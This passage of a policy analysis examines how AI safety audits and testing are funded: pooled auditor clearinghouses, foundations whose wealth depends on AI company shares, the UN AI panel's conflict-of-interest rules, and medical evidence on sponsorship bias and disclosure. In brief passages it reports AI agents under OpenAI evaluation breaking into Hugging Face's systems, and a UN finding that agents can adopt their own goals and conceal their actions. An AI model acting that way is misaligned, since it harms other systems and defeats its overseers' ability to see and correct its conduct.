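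AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's risks may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial stake in finding problems, which neutral assignment does not create by itself. But insurers may have little reason to study a harm that no court would make them pay for, or one so large that it would bankrupt them anyway.

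### The influence that remains

A fund needs to both pool the money and have a neutral body assign the auditors, because these steps solve different problems. Under the Alignment Project's first-round rules, several companies could contribute money and still score applications. If a neutral body assigned an auditor but the developer paid that auditor directly, the developer could delay payment or offer the auditor other work.

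Together they remove the two most direct forms of influence. A developer cannot choose its auditor, so it cannot reward a firm known for mild reports. It also cannot promise the auditor another audit in return for a good result, because the clearinghouse decides who gets the next one. The auditor may still want consulting work from the developer, or its staff may want jobs there. The clearinghouse would need to ban such work for a few years and check for personal interests before each assignment. In a small field, these restrictions could leave only two or three qualified firms, and a developer might easily guess which one it would get.

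Pooling protects much less against a company's threat to withdraw, which is stronger when few companies pay. If 19 companies share a bill equally and one leaves, the others have to pay about 6% more to replace its money. With five AI developers, the remaining four would have to pay 25% more. The largest developers may also pay more than an equal share, which would give the fund a particular reason not to upset them.

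Funders can also influence which subjects are studied. HEI's sponsors help to set its priorities, and developers who pay for a clearinghouse would probably expect a say too. They might favour tests of cybersecurity, where they can show progress, over research on whether chatbots make users dependent. The more awkward subject could then go unfunded even if every auditor were honest and every report accurate. A public body should therefore make the final choice of subjects, and part of the money should be set aside for proposals from outside the industry.

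Finally, the fund would depend on the industry as a whole. If the fee rises with AI companies' revenue, auditors earn more when the industry grows, and they may hesitate to recommend anything that would slow it down, even if no company pressures them. A fixed fee would weaken this link but be harder on small developers. Public money is the better remedy because the clearinghouse could keep working through a bad year for the industry.

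### Whether a voluntary fee could last

HEI's 45 years of industry funding don't prove that companies will keep paying voluntarily, because the law gave them a reason to contribute from the start. Vehicle makers already had to test the effects of their emissions, and the EPA matched their money. An opt-in fee for AI audits has no such support unless the law gives developers a similar reason to join.

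Without one, the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out. Those that joined would pay for audits that might embarrass them, while the others would benefit from any increase in public trust without paying. Whenever a company left, the rest would have to pay more. Companies might keep paying the fee while audits were good publicity, then stop after the first damaging report.

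Developers are beginning to have legal reasons to join. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed that law, as well as two Californian measures on standards for assessors. The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets out when they need independent assessments. A company that has to buy an audit might prefer to buy it through a clearinghouse, if regulators accept the result. Some developers may support the idea even without a legal requirement. fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping around for evaluators.

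The Network cannot tax anyone, and its guidance does not bind companies. Its members could pass laws at home, but agreeing on ten separate fees would take years, and some members might refuse. A Network fund would therefore have to rely on voluntary payments for now. The amounts could be fairly modest. For example, five joint tests a year at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million. If governments paid half, five developers would pay $250,000 each. That is a trivial sum for a large AI company, and governments could replace it if one company left, so a threat to withdraw money would be weak. The company could still refuse access to its models.

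The Network should therefore keep the programme small enough for governments to finish it alone. Companies could commit for three years and give a year's notice before leaving, and the receiving body could hold one year's contributions in reserve. If a company left, the members should announce it publicly and cover the shortfall themselves, at least until the tests under way were complete. Asking the remaining companies to pay more would give each of them more influence. The Network should also assign testers for every project, including those on the models of companies that don't pay, so that a company can't get a friendlier institute by leaving the fund.

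## Foundations whose wealth depends on AI companies, and the dispute over the UN's AI panel

When a developer refuses to pay into a common fund, or leaves one, a foundation could take its place. Foundations do not sell AI models, so they usually have no direct stake in a test's result. But some of the largest funders of AI safety research will probably get much of their future money from shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI. The size of their grants may then depend on the value of the companies that their grantees examine. In September 2026, similar ties between donors and developers led to a public dispute over the UN's scientific panel on AI.

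### The forecast of $40 billion a year

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, pays for work on global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away.

Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave the forecast in an interview with the news site Semafor, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He expects "$40-ish billion" of new American giving a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, as they plan to. The calculation comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. In her model, donors spend 10% of this a year, or $37 billion. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025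 (Fortune, 2026), so AI wealth would add roughly 6%.

The forecast depends heavily on share prices. If the listings created only half the assets that Ransohoff expects, donors would give $18.5 billion a year at the same rate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), published by the news site TNW, argued that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is somewhat exaggerated for now, since Coefficient was already on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 before either company had listed, and its founders made their fortune at Facebook.

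But this dependence is likely to grow. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Berger's figures imply that it spent less than $1 billion in total that year, so other donors may already have supplied a fifth or more. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. If so, a serious accident that lowered AI share prices could also reduce funding for the people investigating it.

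Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation" and said it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between the two companies' chief executives. He did not discuss which AI shares Coefficient's funders own or how it handles conflicts of interest. A member institute would have to ask about both before accepting Coefficient's money.

### The grant to Redwood Research

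In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the attack. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient had helped to start. Smith reported that Coefficient had granted it $36 million in November 2025. Berger said that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

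The grant probably made Redwood more independent of OpenAI, because Redwood can pay its staff without OpenAI's money. But OpenAI still chose its own investigators. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed would have prevented that.

It is harder to tell what Redwood's funders would have wanted it to find. If some of Coefficient's donors own Anthropic shares, they could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, which might help Anthropic win customers. But a report that frightened investors shortly before the listings could lower the value of both companies. Nothing suggests that either interest affected Redwood's analysis. The conflict would be plainer if Redwood examined an incident at Anthropic, because a damaging report would then cost those donors money.

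### How the UN panel gets its money

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel does not test models, but like the Network, it started without its own budget.

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), directs the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources". It also encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors, such as paying for people from developing countries to travel, and does not exclude AI developers. Contributions must be public, but the resolution does not specify whether this includes the amounts and conditions. In February 2026 a journalist asked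 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, how an organisation that was running out of money would support the panel. According to the United Nations transcript, he replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding".

The donors named in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy that also pledged money for research on synthetic content in 2024. None of the four is an AI company. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at Umeå University, criticises the report for not stating the amounts, any conditions, or the division between money and in-kind support.

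A foundation without AI shares can also have strong views about the body it funds. Anamitra Deb, a managing director at Omidyar Network, co-wrote *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, which urged philanthropies to set up an international AI body themselves. The proposal reflects a policy preference rather than a commercial stake, and there is no evidence that Omidyar used its contribution to promote it. Publishing the conditions of the gift would show whether it did.

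### What the members must declare

The disclosure rules for panel members changed during the negotiations. A United Nations (2025) draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped that phrase. The final resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts, which "could include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence". Members must keep their declarations up to date.

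This is still a broad duty, because the words "may affect" cover an interest that has not yet influenced anyone. However, a candidate could now leave out a connection that merely looks bad. The bigger weakness is that the resolution does not specify who assesses the declarations, when a member has to withdraw from a discussion, or whether the public may read them. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the panel's first report.

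The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes such gaps to politics, saying that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* gave the negotiators of a UN panel on chemicals and waste a draft policy while they were still working out how the panel would operate.

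Members are not paid for this work, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so most presumably need an income from elsewhere. Guterres nonetheless described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution". Two work for AI developers. Joelle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse was at a Microsoft laboratory when Guterres nominated him, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú...*. The resolution allows this, as it bars only UN employees and limits the panel to two members from any one organisation.

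Concerns about the panel went beyond companies when the General Assembly appointed its members. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, Inquirer Plus reported. The UN could have answered both objections better if the members' declarations of interest had been published.

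### The allegation of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first single-subject brief, on the Hugging Face incident. Four days later the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties...* (Ahmed, 2026). The article alleges that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", identified in the headline as OpenAI and Anthropic.

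Neither the headline nor the summary names a donor or a panel member. The allegation is best treated as one outlet's claim, because no other news outlet seems to have confirmed it and neither the panel's members nor the donors seem to have replied publicly outside the article.

The UN does not seem to have published its own account of what it acknowledged. An acknowledgement of "conflicts" could mean that some members had declared interests, as the resolution requires, which would be unremarkable. It could also mean that the UN accepted that these interests had affected the panel's work, which would be serious. The headline does not establish the more serious reading. The UN's *FAQ* states that members' duty to disclose interests and their service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial. The UN also states that its staff do not direct the scientific work or approve the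 findings.

In the United Nations brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that OpenAI's case involved neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. These findings are some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that money from a company's backers bought a lenient assessment.

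But a donor who has spent years warning about AI might prefer an alarming report to a lenient one. Before the brief appeared, Tucker and colleagues had already asked why the panel's first report gave so much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and noted that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They argued that readers could not tell whether the panel had judged these risks to be the most important or had followed its members' interests, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. A list of shareholdings would not answer that question, because a scientist can be attached to a research subject without owning any shares.

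### Four links between an expert and a developer

The phrase "ties to funders" can describe relationships of very different strength. Suppose an expert sits on a panel that assesses an AI developer and works for a non-profit that gets 40% of its budget from one donor. The donor owns shares in the developer and, years ago, also gave the developer a grant. The panel's declaration form asks only about employment and shareholdings.

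| Link | Would the expert's form reveal it? | Where the public could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The donor owns shares in the developer | No | A statement by the donor |
| The donor once funded the developer | No | The donor's old grant records |
| The non-profit receives the donor's money | No | The accounts of either one |
| The expert works for the non-profit | Yes, but not who funds it | The expert's biography |

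The form would therefore show only the name of a non-profit. For Barral and Tadesse, it would show employers that develop AI, but where they work is already well known. The UN's actual disclosure duty is broader than this form. An expert whose salary depends on one donor should arguably declare that as a financial or professional interest, though outsiders cannot check whether anyone has.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant from the Alignment Project. OpenAI and Anthropic both back that fund, though LawZero may have received none of their money. There is no evidence that the grant affected the panel's brief or that Bengio failed to declare it. But to find any connection with OpenAI, a reader of his UN biography would have to know about the Alignment Project and look up its backers.

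The size of the donor's grant may matter more to the expert than the donor's shares in the developer, although the shares attract most attention. Suppose the grant provides 40% of the non-profit's budget and the shares make up 60% of the donor's wealth. If the shares lost half their value, the donor would be 30% poorer and, if it cut all its grants in proportion, the non-profit would lose 12% of its budget. One panel report is very unlikely to cause such a fall, and the expert would know that. If the donor disliked the report and ended its grant, however, the non-profit would lose 40% of its budget, so the expert has more reason to worry about annoying the donor than about the developer's share price.

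The shares matter because they give a donor a financial reason to care whether the panel criticises the developer. A donor who has sold them, or never had any, has no such reason. An old grant to a non-profit AI laboratory is a weaker link still, because the donor gets nothing back if the laboratory prospers, though the donor may not enjoy reading that it supported something dangerous. The word "financed" in Byline Times's summary could describe either such a grant or an early investment in shares the donor kept.

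### Whether exclusion would leave panels without experts

Defenders of such links usually argue that almost everyone who understands advanced AI has one. Developers employ many of the leading researchers, foundations pay for much of the work outside the companies, and universities take money from both. The panel's critics also have connections to declare. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received grants from Omidyar Network. Both facts appear below the article.

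This is a strong argument against banning every indirect link. Such a ban would exclude people at non-profits like Redwood, which have the technical skill to examine a developer without working for one. It would favour experts whose employers are rich enough not to need grants, and most such employers are in wealthy countries. It could also leave the panel relying on developers' own accounts of how their systems work.

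It is less convincing as a defence of appointing people who work directly for AI companies. The UN received more than 2,600 applications for 40 places. If only one applicant in ten had no link to developers or their funders, the UN could still have chosen from about 260 people, more than six for each place. Many of them may have lacked the right expertise, and the UN also had to balance countries, disciplines and gender, but these numbers are not evidence that it had to appoint employees of AI companies. The EU applies a stricter rule to its own scientific panel on AI, whose members may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one.

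The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offers a reasonable compromise. It would keep people with direct ties to industry or government off the central expert committee, but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Barral could then explain how a developer tests its models, but would have no vote on the panel's conclusions. WHO similarly lets companies present evidence but not write its advice.

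When an expert's link to a company is indirect, recusal is usually better than exclusion. An expert whose employer depends on a donor with Anthropic shares can still assess research on AI in schools, but should probably leave the room when the panel discusses an incident at Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee to decide such cases, balanced author teams and pooled contributions. They also want the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps its members' forms confidential and has a committee review them, which protects privacy but requires outsiders to trust the committee.

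### How far back to trace the money

Any search for indirect interests needs a limit. Pension funds and university endowments commonly own shares in Microsoft and in Google's parent company, so a rule that counted every holding would implicate nearly every academic. Experts also cannot be expected to know what their employer's donors own.

A workable rule would trace an expert's money back to the employer and then to the employer's main funders. The expert would list all paid positions from the past three years, because people move quickly in this field. Berger expects regulators to hire some staff from organisations that Coefficient funds. The employer would name every funder that supplies more than 15% of its income, the limit INTERPOL sets for a single donor. Each of those funders would then state whether it or any of its main donors owns a substantial stake in an AI developer. A past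 grant to a developer would drop off the list after a few years unless the donor had kept shares or a role there. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but clear ones would at least stop people from deciding for themselves which connections are too remote to mention.

The same questions apply when a foundation offers to sponsor a test for a member institute, but the money is easier to trace because the foundation is the funder. If most of the foundation's money comes from people who own shares in the company under test, the institute should treat the offer as if it came from the company. The institute would then have to refuse Anthropic shareholders' money for a test of Anthropic's models, even if it came through a reputable foundation. The foundation could still pay for work that doesn't compare companies' products, such as translating test questions into Swahili.

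Many donors may soon be competing to fund this kind of work. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes an expectation that the new money will arrive faster than organisations can use it. A non-profit that offends one donor could then find another quite easily, so each donor would have less power. But if the new donors all made their fortunes at the same two companies, they might well object to the same findings. An institute that wants several independent sponsors therefore has to check where each one's money comes from.

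## What studies show about sponsorship and disclosure

The rules discussed so far assume that a sponsor's money can bias research and that readers who know about the money can allow for it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in medicine. They have good evidence that sponsored studies tend to favour their sponsors, but the reasons are harder to establish. The evidence on disclosure is mixed. Disclosure seems to help most when it leads people to refuse a conflict of interest.

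### Results that favour the sponsor

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

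The table gives the pooled results as risk ratios, which compare how common something was in sponsored studies and in other studies. A ratio of 1.27 means it was 27% more common in the sponsored studies. If 50 in 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
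| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The first result has the strongest evidence, which Lundh and colleagues rated as moderate in quality. They rated the evidence on conclusions as low. The interval for harms is so wide that it is consistent with sponsored studies reporting favourable results much more often or much less often than other studies.

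Lundh and colleagues also compared the quality of sponsored and non-sponsored studies. They found no difference in the usual warning signs, such as poor randomisation, patient dropout and unreported outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A sponsored trial can therefore pass the standard checks even though sponsored trials as a group tend to favour the sponsor. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases".

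More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023), Siena and colleagues examined heavily cited trials. Of the 303 that industry alone had paid for, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol, which sets out a trial's methods, made no clear difference. Of the trials with a public protocol, 90% favoured the sponsor, as did 84% of those without one. The sample may exaggerate how often sponsors succeed, because doctors may cite successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones.

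### Why the association does not prove distortion

Companies usually pay for a large drug trial only after earlier research has suggested that the drug works, while a public funder may be more willing to test a doubtful treatment. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if everybody ran them honestly. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a slightly stronger causal claim than such a comparison can support.

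Promising products cannot fully explain the favourable findings of sponsored studies, however. A better drug should improve both a study's results and its conclusions, but the two agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others. Sponsors' influence also appears in reviews, which involve no new trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight. Three of the four reviews with sweetener industry funding had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others, although the two groups had similar rates of methodological weakness. Four reviews are far too few to measure the size of the effect, but it is hard to attribute the difference to better sweeteners.

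A sponsor can also bias the evidence without anyone behaving badly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it, then doesn't interfere with their work. Each scientist is sincere, but the funded ones publish more and advance faster, so the field as a whole moves towards the company's position. A firewall around a single project doesn't prevent this, because the company has already chosen whom to fund.

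A study's design can also favor its sponsor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of its platform's benefits to well-being, accepting results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. Later collaborations on possible harms to the 2020 US election applied a stricter standard that corrected for the number of comparisons. One of them found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but dismissed this as not significant after the correction, although it would have been significant under the lenient threshold. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the example does not show that anyone chose the stricter standard to hide an effect. The alcohol trial had a comparable weakness, because its main outcome left out heart failure.

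### Industry money in AI research

Research on AI funding is much less developed. Abdalla and Abdalla drew attention to the subject in 2021 with *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compared technology companies' relations with universities to the tobacco industry's. They found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* by Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025).

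Gnewuch and colleagues examined about 49,800 papers from ten major AI conferences. They identified funding from the papers' acknowledgements, so they probably missed some of it. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These figures show that company-funded work has a large audience, but not whether its findings favour the companies.

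The study of disclosure closest to this subject concerns social media research, but three of the four companies it covers, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are also major AI developers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently been funded by, worked for or collaborated with the four companies. It found ties covered by the journals' disclosure rules in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified such a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

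Industry ties were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies that blame users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the companies changed scientists' interests or supported scientists whose interests already suited them.

The researchers could compare published funding statements and award lists with CVs for the journals' academic editors. These public sources recorded company funding for only 14% of the years in which an editor had it. An institute that screens its outside experts with a web search would probably miss most of their funding.

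No study seems to have compared the results of developer-funded AI tests with those of independent ones, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs. There may be too few independent tests to compare. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Only eight reran the competing models under the same conditions, and 22 copied at least some competitors' scores from elsewhere.

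Some evidence suggests that the scores developers report for their own models tend to be high. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looked at embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Their scores depend on how the tester words the instruction. Most developers had reported a score above the middle of the range that many plausible wordings produced. A developer could do this innocently by reporting the score from the instruction that worked best during development. An institute testing a sponsor's model could also report a high score if it accepted the sponsor's advice on how to prompt the model.

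### The coin jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University students, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down their own estimate of its value. They earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

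One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator, while in the other the estimator did not know about it. The table shows averages across six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

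| | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. The estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors and earned less than those who did not.

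Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice exaggerate more to make up for it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, which was almost exactly right. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, and the inflated advice cancelled this out. But individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was still the largest of any group. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses from detailed information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This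 time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but the advisers again exaggerated more when they had to disclose.

### How physicians read sponsored trials

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, studied readers of research rather than people giving advice. They sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as randomisation, sample size and length of follow-up. The researchers also varied the funding statement at random, naming a drug company in some summaries and NIH in others.

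The physicians could tell strong trials from weak ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a strong trial. But company funding reduced their confidence in rigorous and weak trials by a similar amount. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors might ignore sound research. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported their view that a trial's methods should matter more to its credibility than its funding.

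The Cochrane review makes the physicians' reaction easier to defend. If standard quality checks do not explain why sponsored trials look better, readers have some reason to discount even a sponsored trial that passes them all. Nobody knows how much of the gap is bias, so it is unclear how large the discount should be. Sponsors could still gain from paying for rigorous work, because the physicians trusted a strong company trial more than a weak one.

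The experiment may overstate how much people react to disclosure. Participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). A busy doctor might not notice the funding line. A later randomised trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such statements greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions.

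### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can refuse an incentive to give biased advice, an option the advisers with the coin jars did not have. Advisers helped other people estimate how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the other person guessed too high. In the second, advisers could choose between this kind of payment and a smaller one for an accurate guess.

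| | No choice, undisclosed | No choice, disclosed | Choice, undisclosed | Choice, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice above the true number | 29 dots | 92 dots | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Guesses within ten dots of the truth | 27% | 13% | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure backfired in the first experiment, as it had in the coin study. In the second, it made the average advice much better, because many advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict of interest chose not to have one. Most of those who avoided a conflict gave ethical reasons.

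A third experiment, with 248 advisers, added a group that could choose whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. Every adviser in the voluntary group who refused the conflict disclosed that they had done so. Disclosure helped only because more advisers refused the conflict. Those who accepted it overstated the number of dots by about 145 whether or not they had to disclose.

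Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish them, or when professional norms told them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these results would not hold in ordinary life, because the experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually believe, and claim, that it was the right choice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one because most bias in research is unintentional and involves no lie.

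*Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes how laws that require disclosure have also had mixed effects. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law of 2012 barely changed the average payment from drug companies to prescribers, but led to higher payments to fewer of them. In states that published such payments, doctors who had accepted more than $100 received more afterwards, while those who had accepted less than $100 received less, perhaps because disclosure deterred people with little to gain.

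### What carries over to the Network

Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment is the best model for a cash offer, because a member institute can refuse the money. Disclosure could discourage it from accepting an offer that would look bad, but only if its managers know beforehand that the public will soon learn the details. An entry in an annual report a year later would probably have less effect. But an institute whose job is to test a developer's unreleased models cannot avoid depending on the developer for access, so its position is closer to that of the advisers with the coin jars. Disclosing this dependence is still right, but there is little reason to expect it to make the institute more careful.

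The size of these effects does not apply to an institute that receives a fixed payment in advance. Advisers in the experiments earned more for each exaggeration, whereas the institute gets the same sum whatever it reports. Its incentive to exaggerate is the hope of another grant, which is weaker and less certain. Staff could still feel that disclosure has warned readers, and take less care over a doubtful choice of method.

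The Network's readers are better prepared than students who see a jar for ten seconds. Governments have technical staff and can compare several reports. They can also disregard a report without offending anyone, which matters because, as Cain and Banker note, people sometimes follow advice they distrust to avoid insulting the adviser. But members of the Network may find it harder to disregard each other's reports, since openly doubting a partner's sponsored test risks a diplomatic quarrel. The physicians were experts, and they still marked down good trials along with bad ones, so an institute should expect to lose some credibility if it takes a developer's money, even if its test is excellent.

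AI tests are easier to repeat than most medical trials. Another institute can often rerun an automated test within days if it has the questions, the settings and access to the model, while repeating a study that follows thousands of patients takes years. False results are therefore easier to expose, which partly creates the conditions in which disclosure reduced bias in the laboratory. But rerunning a test does not show whether its questions were chosen fairly. To judge that, readers need to know which versions the institute tried and dropped, as they would under the Health Effects Institute's rule that researchers report every analysis.

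*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that repeated runs of many tests vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points when the set-up is unchanged, and that changes to the prompt or other settings can affect scores more. At the upper end of that range, a sponsor's model could lead a competitor by two points by chance. A test of five or six models gives readers little other evidence for judging such a lead, so the institute should publish the spread of its results as well as the average.

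The Network also runs too few tests to detect sponsorship bias by counting favourable results, as medical researchers did. Suppose that half of all independent tests favour the developer and that sponsorship raises this share by 27%, as in the Cochrane review. By the usual statistical standards, the Network would need about 210 sponsored and 210 independent tests to have a good chance of detecting the bias, which would take more than 80 years at five tests a year. The Network would learn far more if a second institute, with no money from the sponsor, chose its own questions and tested the same models.

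## The cases compared, and the rules applied to one sponsored testing project

The best check on a sponsored test would be a second test by an institute that chose its own questions, but that would add a good deal to the cost. So readers of most sponsored tests will have to rely on the institute's funding terms. The cases differ enough to suggest which terms matter.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Funder's interest | Receiving body | Who chose the work | What became public, and when | Outcome |
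|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content pledges | Mixed; AI developers behind one of six funders | None; funders kept separate accounts | Each funder | Names and sums in November 2024; little about payments | Most of the money hard to trace |
| Alignment Project | Developers whose models UK AISI tests | Unclear for OpenAI's money | UK AISI's panels; funders could score applications | OpenAI's sum in February 2026; none for Microsoft or Anthropic | 60 grants; second round unlikely in 2026 |
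| IAEA fuel bank | No commercial stake known | IAEA | NTI had the idea; governments approved it | Main conditions with the offer in 2006 | Bank built |
| Philip Morris and INTERPOL | Promotion of its tracking system | INTERPOL | INTERPOL, by its own account | Sum and purpose in 2012; no contract found | Treaty parties refused INTERPOL a seat |
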